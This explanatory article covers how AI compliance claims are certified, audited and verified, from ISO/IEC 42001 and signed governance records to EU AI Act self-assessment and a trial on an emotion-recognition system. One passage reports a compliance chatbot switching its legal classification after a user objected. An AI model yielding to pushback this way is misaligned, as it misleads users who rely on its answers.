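# Self-certified and independently tested compliance claims for AI systems

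## What a compliance claim is and who can check it

A compliance claim is a statement that an AI system or its developer meets a stated requirement, such as a law, a standard or a published policy. Developers make these claims to regulators and the public, vendors make them to customers, and employers make them about the software they use on job applicants. Some companies self-certify, meaning they check their own systems and declare them compliant. Others bring in an outsider, who may run experiments on the system or read the paperwork.

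Suppose a vendor of software for screening job applications tells an employer that its tool meets a fairness rule, which requires the share of women it passes on to interview to be at least four fifths of the share of men. In support, the vendor sends a two-page report that gives pass rates of 30 per cent for men and 26 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.87. The employer can check that the division is right, but the report's figures cannot settle most of the other things the employer would want to know: whether the record is well formed, whether it is unaltered and from its stated author, whether the vendor ran the stated test on the stated model and data, whether the result reflects behaviour in use, whether the vendor reported all relevant results, and whether the system on offer is the one the vendor tested.

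The employer could also test the tool on its own past applicants, but this would be a weak test for a small employer. With 200 men and 200 women, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a ratio of 0.87 runs from about 0.63 to 1.19, so the result would be consistent with a tool that plainly breaks the rule or one that favours women.

### First, second and third parties

The usual vocabulary for compliance claims comes from manufacturers and their customers, who had the same problem long before AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, and classifies assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessment is performed by the person or organisation that provides the object or is itself the object. A second-party assessment is performed by someone with a user's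 interest in the object, such as a purchaser. A third-party assessment is performed by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. For a hiring tool, a test by the vendor is first-party, a test by the employer is second-party, and a test by a laboratory that neither sells the tool nor wants to use it is third-party.

Under these definitions, a consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party assessment, so the word "external" in a brochure is little proof that a second or third party did the work. Regulators and consumer groups count as second parties because they represent users. Writers on AI mostly ignore this and count government testers as third parties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats the UK's AI Security Institute as a third party. ISO/IEC defines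 independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority and does not mention payment. An auditor whom the vendor chooses and pays can therefore be a third party, regardless of how the fee affects the auditor's incentives.

### Certification, accreditation, audit and testing

ISO/IEC calls a first party's statement that its product meets the requirements a "declaration" and reserves "certification" for statements by third parties. "Self-certification" is therefore a contradiction in the official vocabulary, though the term is now too widely used to replace.

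An accreditation body examines certifiers and vouches for their competence, impartiality and consistency. BSI, a British certification company, certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has accredited BSI to do this, and BSI was the first certifier to receive that accreditation from UKAS, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*. The accreditation is a judgement of BSI's work as a certifier, not of any customer's AI.

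Accreditation bodies also need criteria, and for this standard they have ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. According to a summary by the standards retailer iTeh, it covers matters such as how certifiers choose an audit team and how long an audit should take. People who test the most advanced models had no comparable scheme at the start of 2026, when Brundage and colleagues urged the field to set one up. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the same point by asking who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if accreditation became compulsory.

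Audits and tests are activities, while certification and accreditation are statements that follow from them. An auditor gathers relevant information about an object and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. A tester determines one or more of the object's characteristics by a set procedure. An audit may include tests but doesn't have to. For example, an auditor who interviews the vendor's engineers, reads the two-page report and confirms that it has the required contents has audited the hiring tool. Testing the tool means putting applications into it and counting those that get through.

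Who checks a claim and how deeply they check it are separate matters. The vendor's own staff might run ten thousand invented applications through the tool, with access to its code and training data, while a fully independent third party might spend two days reading documents. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for outside verification, contrasts an audit of a company's paperwork with an "independent crash-test of the product". Independent testing in the strict sense requires a party with no stake in the result to run the tests itself.

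Brundage and colleagues observe that leading AI companies' statements about their own systems draw on insider access but lack credibility, while outsiders without the conflict of interest often cannot see enough to assess the risk. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, as ordinary users can. They seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Some providers switched to a weaker version of the model when their servers were overloaded, without telling the evaluators. An honest outsider working under these limits may well produce a worse test than a self-interested insider. The same paper proposes four "assurance levels" to show how much an audit took on trust.

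An independent check of a specific claim can still miss important problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, advised policymakers to match both the independence and the specificity of an assessment to its purpose, and warned them against pursuing specificity at the expense of broader inquiry (CDT, 2025). The four-fifths rule, for example, is so specific that an outsider could carefully confirm the ratio without checking whether the tool rejects older applicants or misreads foreign degrees.

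### Procedures, documents and behaviour

Claims also differ in what they are about. The vendor might state on its sales page that the company has a process for catching biased tools, that its bias report contains everything the law requires, and that the tool passes women at a rate at least four fifths of the rate for men. The first claim is about the company's procedures, the second is about a document, and the third is about the system's behaviour. A customer who reads quickly may treat evidence for one claim as evidence for all three.

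ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for procedures. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the arrangements by which an organisation governs the AI it develops or uses. *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, a guide by the software vendor CyberSaint, lists 38 controls under nine objectives, from which the organisation selects in a document called a Statement of Applicability. ISO QSL (2026), a certification body, says a company uses the system to set its rules for AI and decide "what good looks like". On that description, the organisation under examination sets much of the criteria it is judged against.

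Those who sell or hold the certificate are frank about its limits. ISO QSL says the standard is not a standard for AI tools. BSI tells prospective customers that it does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. In *ISO 42001*, Yacini (2026), writing for a company that went through certification, explains that it does not establish that a model is accurate or unbiased. These admissions are easy to believe because sellers and holders both have a commercial interest in making the certificate sound as strong as possible.

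Suppose the hiring vendor seeks certification. Its procedure requires a bias test before every release and names a manager to review the result. The test gives a ratio of 0.70. The manager records it, accepts the risk for now and schedules a review. An auditor who samples the file finds a test, a named reviewer, a reasoned decision and a review date, and may see nothing wrong with the management system, even though the tool breaks the four-fifths rule. The certificate also might not cover the team that built the tool, even if it has the vendor's name on it, because the "organisation" in the standard can be a single department of a larger one, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

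Such a certificate still has some value. Buyers know less than sellers, and *AI Certification*, a review of existing schemes, presents certification as a way to narrow that gap. The review describes two common failures. A company may display the symbol without following the practice behind it, or it may follow the practice and the scheme still misses its goal. A good management audit guards against the first, while the vendor with a ratio of 0.70 is an example of the second. A working procedure makes it more likely that somebody noticed the 0.70, which is some evidence about the tool, but a buyer who wants the ratio itself has to get it from a test.

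Documents fall in between. A bias report has structural conformance if it has every required field, the right format and a valid signature, but the rates in it can still be wrong.

### The proposal for verifiable claims

Much of the present discussion goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of a workshop in April 2019. At the time, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. As a remedy, the paper proposes that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and argument. "We build fair hiring tools" hardly qualifies, but "Version 4.2 passed women at 0.87 times the rate of men on last year's applications" does, because someone with the right access could show it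 to be false.

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues deliberately set a loose standard of proof. They sought evidence that would make a claim more or less likely to be true, whereas formal verification, a branch of computer science, seeks mathematical certainty that a technical claim holds. They conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all. They looked for ways to produce evidence through institutions, software and hardware, and their first recommendation was a task force on how to conduct third-party audits and who should pay for them.

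Brundage and colleagues (2026) report that outsiders studying leading models still mostly measure what the models do, and much less often confirm particular claims by their developers. One reason they give is that companies have rarely made claims specific enough to confirm. Developers who expect scrutiny have a strong reason to keep their claims vague, because vague claims can't be refuted.

### Why developers mostly check themselves

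Self-certification is common for good reasons. The developer knows the system best and already has the code, data and logs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, argues that outside assessments complement internal ones but cannot replace them, which is true even though it also serves the industry's interest. An internal team can also repeat a test every time the model changes, without negotiating a contract, sharing secrets or finding the money for an outside audit.

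Assessors are also in short supply. Brundage and colleagues (2026) estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate the safety of the most advanced models employ perhaps a few hundred people full-time. The wider market is bigger, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of the more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market. If every chatbot and spam filter needed an outside audit, the available assessors would immediately be fully occupied, mostly with systems that matter little.

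The worry about self-certification is that the same party designs the test, marks it and profits from a pass, and can leave out bad results. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. It scores each on how fully it reported evaluations of topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The gap is partly due to sampling, because third-party studies were included only if they had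 evaluated something, whereas developers' reports were included even if they did not mention these topics. The scores also measure the detail of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation.

Only developers can report with authority on some topics, such as where the training data came from and the living conditions of the workers who label and moderate it. Yet only 8 per cent of the developers' reports mentioned that labour at all. One interviewee at a for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A company's knowledge and access make a good check possible, but they don't give it a reason to publish the results.

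### Outside assessment in 2026

Interest in third-party assessment of AI has grown quickly. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys US state and congressional bills, executive actions and industry plans. The proposals call for external assessment but otherwise have little in common. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes some that would require audits of particular uses, some that would license private bodies to certify models, and others that would have a government office approve systems before release or place assessors inside the companies.

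In practice, independent checking is still limited. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that evaluators who needed more than a customer's view of a system depended on the developer's discretion for access, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. But the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, from September 2026, overstates the problem when it holds that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors the companies select. Academics test public products without asking permission, and government institutes in the US and the UK have examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to independent external evaluation, provided they can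 find qualified assessors, though signing is voluntary.

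## What software can verify in a governance record, and where it stops

A governance record is a structured file in which an organisation describes its AI systems, the tests it ran on them and the results. Each item has its own named field, so a program can check the file without a person reading it. Several authors proposed formats for such records in 2026, usually with digital signatures and other cryptography. Software can verify a good deal about the file but very little about the AI system it describes.

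### Two schemes

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes a record of how an organisation governed its AI over a fixed period. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft comes from one company, Certisyn, and the IETF has not adopted it.

The record must identify the organisation, the period, the organisation's claims, the kinds of evidence behind them and the outside "issuing partner" that vouches for the result. It also gives a maturity level for each of eight areas, such as access control, logging and incident response. "Documented" means policies exist, with at least three months of evidence. "Operational" means the organisation follows them, with six months of evidence. "Adversarial-ready" means they withstand attack, with twelve months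 of evidence. The overall level is normally the lowest of the eight.

In Hillier's scheme, the issuer's software looks for empty fields and also compares claims with evidence. For example, it compares a company's list of its AI systems with logs of the AI services its staff signed in to. This could reveal a system that an honest company had forgotten to list, but the logs come from the company's own computers. The draft's abstract describes the attestations as "independently reconstructable", yet an outsider could reconstruct one only with the evidence and the scoring method, and the draft leaves the method out of scope. The draft also states that it "does not address the correctness or safety of the AI Systems".

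Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* sets out three levels for software that follows the specifications of its Agent Governance Toolkit, which controls what AI agents may do. Baseline covers two specifications, Standard six and Advanced all nine, and each specification has a file of tests. The tests run only the control layer around the AI, so a product could pass all of them while the model inside it gave bad advice.

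To claim conformance, a company runs the tests itself, links to the results or shows them privately to Microsoft's maintainers, and asks the maintainers to add it to a public list. It needs at least one deployment, which can be an evaluation. Advanced claims also need a sample of the audit log and evidence from the hardware. Microsoft does not require anyone else to rerun the tests, so this is self-certification against a detailed specification. Even Microsoft's own entries are hard to interpret. Its .NET version has the Standard level, but the list shows tests for only two of the six specifications, and a buyer can't tell whether the entry is just abbreviated.

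### A check, step by step

*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues for a common international format and includes a sample record for an invented tool that screens résumés. The sample record shows what a checking program would do.

The program first looks for the mandatory fields, such as the tool's version and purpose, the test data and the results. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), another Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, requires software to reject any record that lacks a mandatory field.

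The program next checks the values. An accuracy must lie between 0 and 1, and a date must be a real date. The sample record gives 0.82 as the lowest ratio between the selection rates of different age groups, with a threshold of 0.80, so the program can confirm that the reported figure is above the reported threshold.

The program then compares fields with each other. In the sample, the developer tested the tool on 10 January 2026 and issued the record on 15 January, which is the right order. The technical documentation and the tool have the same version number, 2.3.1.

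The sample also contains hashes, including one of a third-party report. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A recipient who has a copy of the report can compute its hash and compare it with the hash in the record. A match shows that the copy is the report the record refers to, but not whether the report is any good.

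Hashes can also protect a whole log. In the audit logs that Microsoft requires, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must recompute every later one to hide the change. The log's owner could do that, so the protection is much stronger if an outsider keeps a copy of the latest hash.

Reilly also uses hashes to conceal fields. Publishing the hash of a short answer such as "none" would conceal little, because a reader could hash the likely answers and see which one matched. Reilly therefore hashes the answer together with the field's name and a random number of at least 128 bits. The developer can later give a regulator the answer and random number for that one field, and the regulator can confirm that the developer has not changed the answer since publishing the hash.

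After checking the hashes, the software checks the signature. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software uses the private key and the record to produce a signature, and the recipient's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the record. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this record. The recipient still needs a reliable way to know whose key it is, and anyone who steals the private key can sign records as its owner.

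Finally, the program checks the timestamp. The issue date in the record is weak evidence because the developer typed it. Stronger evidence comes from an independent service that signs the record's hash together with the current time, or from a public log that includes the hash. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an IETF standard, describes logs that issue a signed receipt for every statement they accept. Such a receipt shows that the record existed by a certain time, so a developer cannot write it after an accident and backdate it. The receipt doesn't show whether or when anyone ran the test.

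### Why a checker cannot separate identical records

A program that checks a governance record has only the record as input, so its answer depends on the record alone. If an honest developer and a dishonest developer can both submit the same record, any such program must give both the same answer and cannot tell them apart. Adding more rules doesn't help, and neither does replacing the program with a very capable AI model that reads the record closely, because the input is the same. A checker that answered partly at random would accept both with the same probability.

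The argument also works with a single company, which avoids the objection that two companies' records always differ because each signs with its own key. The company can write "97 per cent" and sign with the same key whether its tool is right 97 per cent of the time or 88 per cent.

Suppose the company tests the tool on 10,000 past applications, of which 1,000 came from suitable candidates, and the tool classifies 8,800 correctly. The company instead reports that the tool recognised 950 of the suitable candidates and 8,750 of the unsuitable ones, for a total of 9,700. The record passes every check, although it overstates the accuracy by nine percentage points. All required fields are present, and the accuracy of 0.97 is in range and agrees with the counts. The hashes match because the company hashed the real model and test data. The signature is valid because the company signed the record,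 and the timestamp is correct because the company registered the record at that time.

The company could also reach 97 per cent without inventing any numbers, by discarding 928 of the tool's mistakes as "unreadable applications" and reporting 8,800 correct answers out of 9,072.

According to Wasi and colleagues, a signature guarantees a record's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not its truthfulness. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, applies the point to logs that an AI agent's own software writes and signs, where "the witness is also the suspect". Sokolov compares such a log to an aircraft logbook filled in by the crew, as opposed to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer.

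Hillier's draft requires that the same claims and the same evidence always produce the same record. This rule is sensible because it stops an issuer from favouring some companies over others. But it also means that a company with convincing false evidence gets the same record as a company with identical evidence that is true.

A governance record can be misleading even if nobody lied. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for assessing language models against the EU AI Act, points out that developers write release documents after the test run. If they then repeat or update the run, the filed document may no longer describe the evaluation behind the current figures, even though it is still well formed and its signature is still valid.

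The argument assumes that a false record costs no more to produce than a true one, which may not always hold. In the example, the false record costs less because a company can type in 97 per cent without getting a better tool or testing it on 10,000 applications. If false records were expensive or risky, fewer companies with an 88 per cent tool would submit them, and the record would become better evidence. Signatures from hardware, repeat tests by outsiders and penalties for false reports all make false records more expensive or risky.

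### The six questions

The employer in the hiring example wanted to know six things about the vendor's report. Software that has only the record can determine the first two.

| Question | What a program can tell from the record alone |
|---|---|
| Is the record well formed? | Yes. This is structural conformance. |
| Is it unaltered and from its stated author? | Yes, if the author kept the key secret and the recipient knows whose key it is. |
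| Did the developer run the stated test on the stated model and data? | No. Hashes identify the files but not what the developer did with them. |
| Does the result reflect behaviour in use? | No. |
| Did the developer report all relevant results? | No. A program can find an empty field but not an unmentioned test. |
| Is the system in use the one the developer tested? | No. Someone with access to the system in use would have to compare its hash with the one in the record. |

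Reilly tries to address omissions by having the organisation periodically sign a statement of which systems its register should cover and how it searched for them. This is useful because an organisation that has described its search can't easily claim later that nobody looked. But the organisation also writes this statement, and a false one can look just like a true one.

### Objections to the argument

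The first objection is that liars are often careless, and software is good at catching careless mistakes. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes a way to catch them in tests that sort cases into two classes. The method checks whether any set of right and wrong answers could have produced all the reported scores together.

*mlscorecheck* (2023), a software package that applies the method, includes an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. If the classifier gets 81 of the positives and 850 of the negatives right, its accuracy is 931/1,100, or 0.8464. A reported accuracy of 0.8474 would be impossible, because 932 correct answers would give 0.8473 and 933 would give 0.8482. The package can detect this inconsistency without access to the model or the data.

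Such checks take little effort and are worth running. Suppose 100 vendors claim 97 per cent accuracy, 20 of the claims are false, and the checks catch half of the false ones but none of the true ones. The share of false claims among those remaining falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent, or 10 out of 90. However, the checks test only whether the scores are possible, so a vendor that invents the counts and calculates the scores from them will pass. If the checking software is public, vendors can also run it before they submit anything, so it will catch only the very careless ones.

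A better objection is that a signed record creates liability, which directly challenges the premise about cost. A company that signs a false figure can't later deny having reported it. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency does not prevent dishonest issuers "but it holds them accountable". Reilly writes that registers "cannot detect a determined liar" but can show who told the lie and when. Wasi and colleagues add that a false claim becomes provable instead of merely disputable.

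This benefit depends on someone first discovering that the true figure is 88 per cent, and the signature doesn't help with that. Hillier's draft lets an issuing partner revoke a record if the evidence turns out to be false, but gives no procedure for finding out. Even if someone discovers the true figure, the company may say it made an honest mistake. How well a signature deters false claims therefore depends on how likely somebody is to test the system independently and on what happens to companies that get caught.

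Finally, the argument does not apply to properties wholly contained in the artifact. A program can compute a file's hash, confirm that a record has a licence field, or recalculate a ratio from two reported rates, and a dishonest developer cannot fake the result. A program can also read which licence the field names, but it cannot determine whether the developer had the right to use the data under that licence. Reilly similarly warns that the field for a system's risk class records how the operator classified the system, not what the system is.

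A hash mismatch would expose an audit report that somebody edited or swapped after registration, but not one that the developer invented and then hashed. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable rules on high-risk AI, mistakenly lists fake audits among the frauds that a "hash mismatch" would expose. Requiring the auditor's own signature would stop a developer from forging a report in a real auditor's name. The developer could still find an auditor who will sign anything.

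### Automated compliance checking

Other researchers want software to judge compliance itself, not just the form of a record. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that AI systems change too quickly for people to keep checking them by hand. They propose an automatic "Inspector" that would continually assess whether a system obeys the law. The Inspector would need complete, current and verifiable information. If a damaging fact were missing, it would wrongly find the system compliant, which they consider an especially serious error. They also say that verifying information from untrusted suppliers, without direct access to what it describes, is an open problem. The Inspector they describe would therefore need a separate solution to the problem of false records.

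Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, built a program that checks AI systems against 43 pass-or-fail criteria drawn from requirements of the EU AI Act. It runs before and after a developer releases a new version. On an advisory chatbot, the program found all eight problems that a team of lawyers and engineers had found by hand. The automated review took 18 hours of labour instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures it flagged.

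Hashes were most useful for one of the eight problems. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the system. Over three rebuilds, the share of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. The program detected the first rebuild from the collection's new hash, while the company's existing documentation did not change.

This goes well beyond checking a record, because the program runs tests on the actual system. But the developer operates the program, so an outsider who receives only its output is back to judging a record. The developer's own claims also affect how strict the test is. For resistance to attacks, the required pass rate is

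required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerance),

where the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard and the claimed rate comes from the developer's documentation. With a floor of 80 per cent and a tolerance of 5 points, a developer that claims 95 per cent must achieve 90, while one that claims 85 need only achieve 80. A modest claim earns an easier test. Paul and Nandy reduce the problem by recording all three numbers, so that an assessor can dispute them. They also acknowledge that they tried the program on only two systems, that others may interpret the law differently, and that a pass certifies only the criteria they encoded.

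Most small companies will first meet much simpler tools. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools, most of them online questionnaires. The best known had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. None visibly checked whether a user's answers made sense before drawing a legal conclusion from them. A user could leave out an awkward fact or try different descriptions until the result improved.

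The tools were better at sorting systems into the law's risk categories than at examining the duties that come with each category. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on prohibited and high-risk systems, but only four or five covered each of the detailed duties, such as those on data, record-keeping and accuracy. Checking those duties requires evidence that a short questionnaire can't collect. At least one tool calculated a compliance score without making clear what the score was based on.

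Tao and colleagues also generated 48 reports by answering eight of the questionnaires for each of six invented systems. On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is right because the law often depends on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports seldom identified the missing fact that would settle the question. A separate chatbot tool classified the same system as prohibited when it ran on one language model and as high-risk when it ran on a newer one. In another conversation, it changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The second answer was correct, but a user who was wrong could have objected too.

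## Self-assessment under the EU AI Act: an emotion recognition system

A company whose AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act must carry out a conformity assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service. For most high-risk systems, the company does the whole assessment itself.

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and biometrics. The biometrics category includes software that infers emotions from faces. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts and medical devices, and AI that works as a safety component in such a product can also be high-risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

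The Act sets out two assessment procedures of its own. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider assesses its own system. The provider is the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments.

### Internal control, step by step

Internal control has three steps, set out in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), an online copy of the law. The provider first checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI, complies with Article 17 of the Act. It then uses its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring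 the system after release are consistent with that documentation.

None of these steps requires a new test. The provider should already have tested the system during development, against metrics and thresholds it had defined beforehand, and recorded the results in the documentation. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no numerical minimum. The hiring vendor from the earlier example would therefore choose a threshold, run the test, document the result and then review that documentation itself.

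The provider next signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the Act's requirements. Signing makes the provider legally responsible for the system's compliance, and it must keep the declaration for ten years. It also adds the CE mark, which appears on other products such as toys and kettles. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer can tell whether anyone outside the company assessed the system.

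For most uses in Annex III, the provider must also register the system in a public EU database, along with the system's purpose, the declaration and the instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's accuracy. The database does not contain the test data or the technical documentation, so the public can read the accuracy claim but cannot check it. Police and migration systems go in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

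No authority has to approve a self-assessed system before it goes on sale. National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on the market, can demand the technical documentation and the training and test data. They can also obtain the source code if other ways of checking have failed. An authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it, and can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it.

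A provider that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1 per cent. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and amendments in 2026 extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a fine of at most €3 million for breaching its duties, rather than €15 million.

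### Which systems may take which route

The choice of route depends mainly on the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 43* of the Act.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, including emotion recognition, whose provider fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system whose provider did not or could not fully apply them | A notified body |
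| Any other use in Annex III, such as hiring or education | The provider |
| AI in a product under one of the laws in Annex I | Whoever assesses the product under that law |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If suitable standards don't exist, the Commission can write "common specifications" that serve the same purpose.

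Without standards, a company that sells emotion recognition has to go to a notified body. This rule for biometrics makes sense because a detailed outside standard leaves a provider less freedom to invent its own criteria. But the Act does not apply the same reasoning to hiring software, whose providers still assess themselves when there are no standards and have more freedom in how they do so. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

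When a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after release, however, changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The requirement to reassess partly addresses the question of whether the system in use is the one the provider tested, but it depends on the provider first recognising a change as substantial.

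### The law and the standards at the end of 2026

The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in the law are the late arrival of standards and national authorities.

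Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. A company could release an emotion recognition system in November 2027 and sell the same design for years without a conformity assessment, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption does not affect the Act's bans, which have covered emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.

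In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for the necessary standards. The two organisations missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. To save time, they agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on the draft goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this exceptional measure, under which comments from the consultation can't be addressed until the next version. Providers could therefore get a presumption of conformity from a standard with faults already identified in the consultation. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called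 for more openness about how the standards are developed.

The first standard to appear, EN 18286 on quality management systems, changes little for emotion recognition, although *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) says it "changes everything". Article 43 lets a biometrics provider assess itself if it has applied standards for the requirements on the AI system, such as those on data and accuracy. EN 18286 instead covers the company's procedures, a separate duty under Article 17. The European Parliament lists the remaining standards as still in development in October 2026.

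If the duties applied today, a provider of an emotion recognition system could not use internal control. This may change before December 2027, but only if the missing standards are finished and pass a review. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each standard against the Act before publishing a reference to it in the Official Journal.

The designation of notified bodies has also been slow. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline, most member states were behind schedule in naming the authorities that run the system. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some states had yet to appoint the authorities that designate notified bodies for AI in medical devices. A notified body also needs a designation for the kind of system it assesses, and the 2026 amendments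 give emotion recognition its own code.

### A trial on an art installation

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, carried out a complete self-assessment of an emotion recognition system. The system comes from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films a viewer's face and the emotions detected by the software determine how the film on the screen develops. The original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers built a close copy as their baseline. The copy classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

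Autischer and colleagues used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, instead of following Annex VI. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire in which the assessor collects evidence about a system under six headings: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it assesses a particular AI system. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the Act was final, and Autischer and colleagues make clear that passing it does not establish compliance with the Act.

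Answering the fairness questions revealed that the baseline's photographs came with no information about race, gender or age, so nobody could say whether the system worked equally well for different groups. When the researchers added this information, they found that white faces were heavily over-represented.

The problem with reliability was harder to see. The available documentation focused on accuracy, which was 53.88 per cent on a set of validation images. Random guessing among four emotions would be right about 25 per cent of the time, so the baseline looked mediocre but clearly better than chance. The researchers did not look at its confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the emotion it chose, until they ran further tests and found that it was about 27 per cent.

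They also measured the entropy of the four probabilities, which shows how evenly a system spreads them:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄).

Entropy is 0 when one emotion gets all the probability. It is highest when each emotion gets 25 per cent, as in pure guessing, where

H = −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

The baseline's entropy was 1.38, about what probabilities of 27, 25, 24 and 24 per cent, for example, would give (1.385). The accuracy figure had not shown how close the probabilities were, because it counts only how often the top answer is right.

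The baseline's top answer was right about twice as often as a guess would be, so its narrow lead over the other answers was informative. Autischer and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the baseline was not dependable. The clear defect was in the probabilities, because anyone who used them to decide when to ignore the system would almost always have ignored it.

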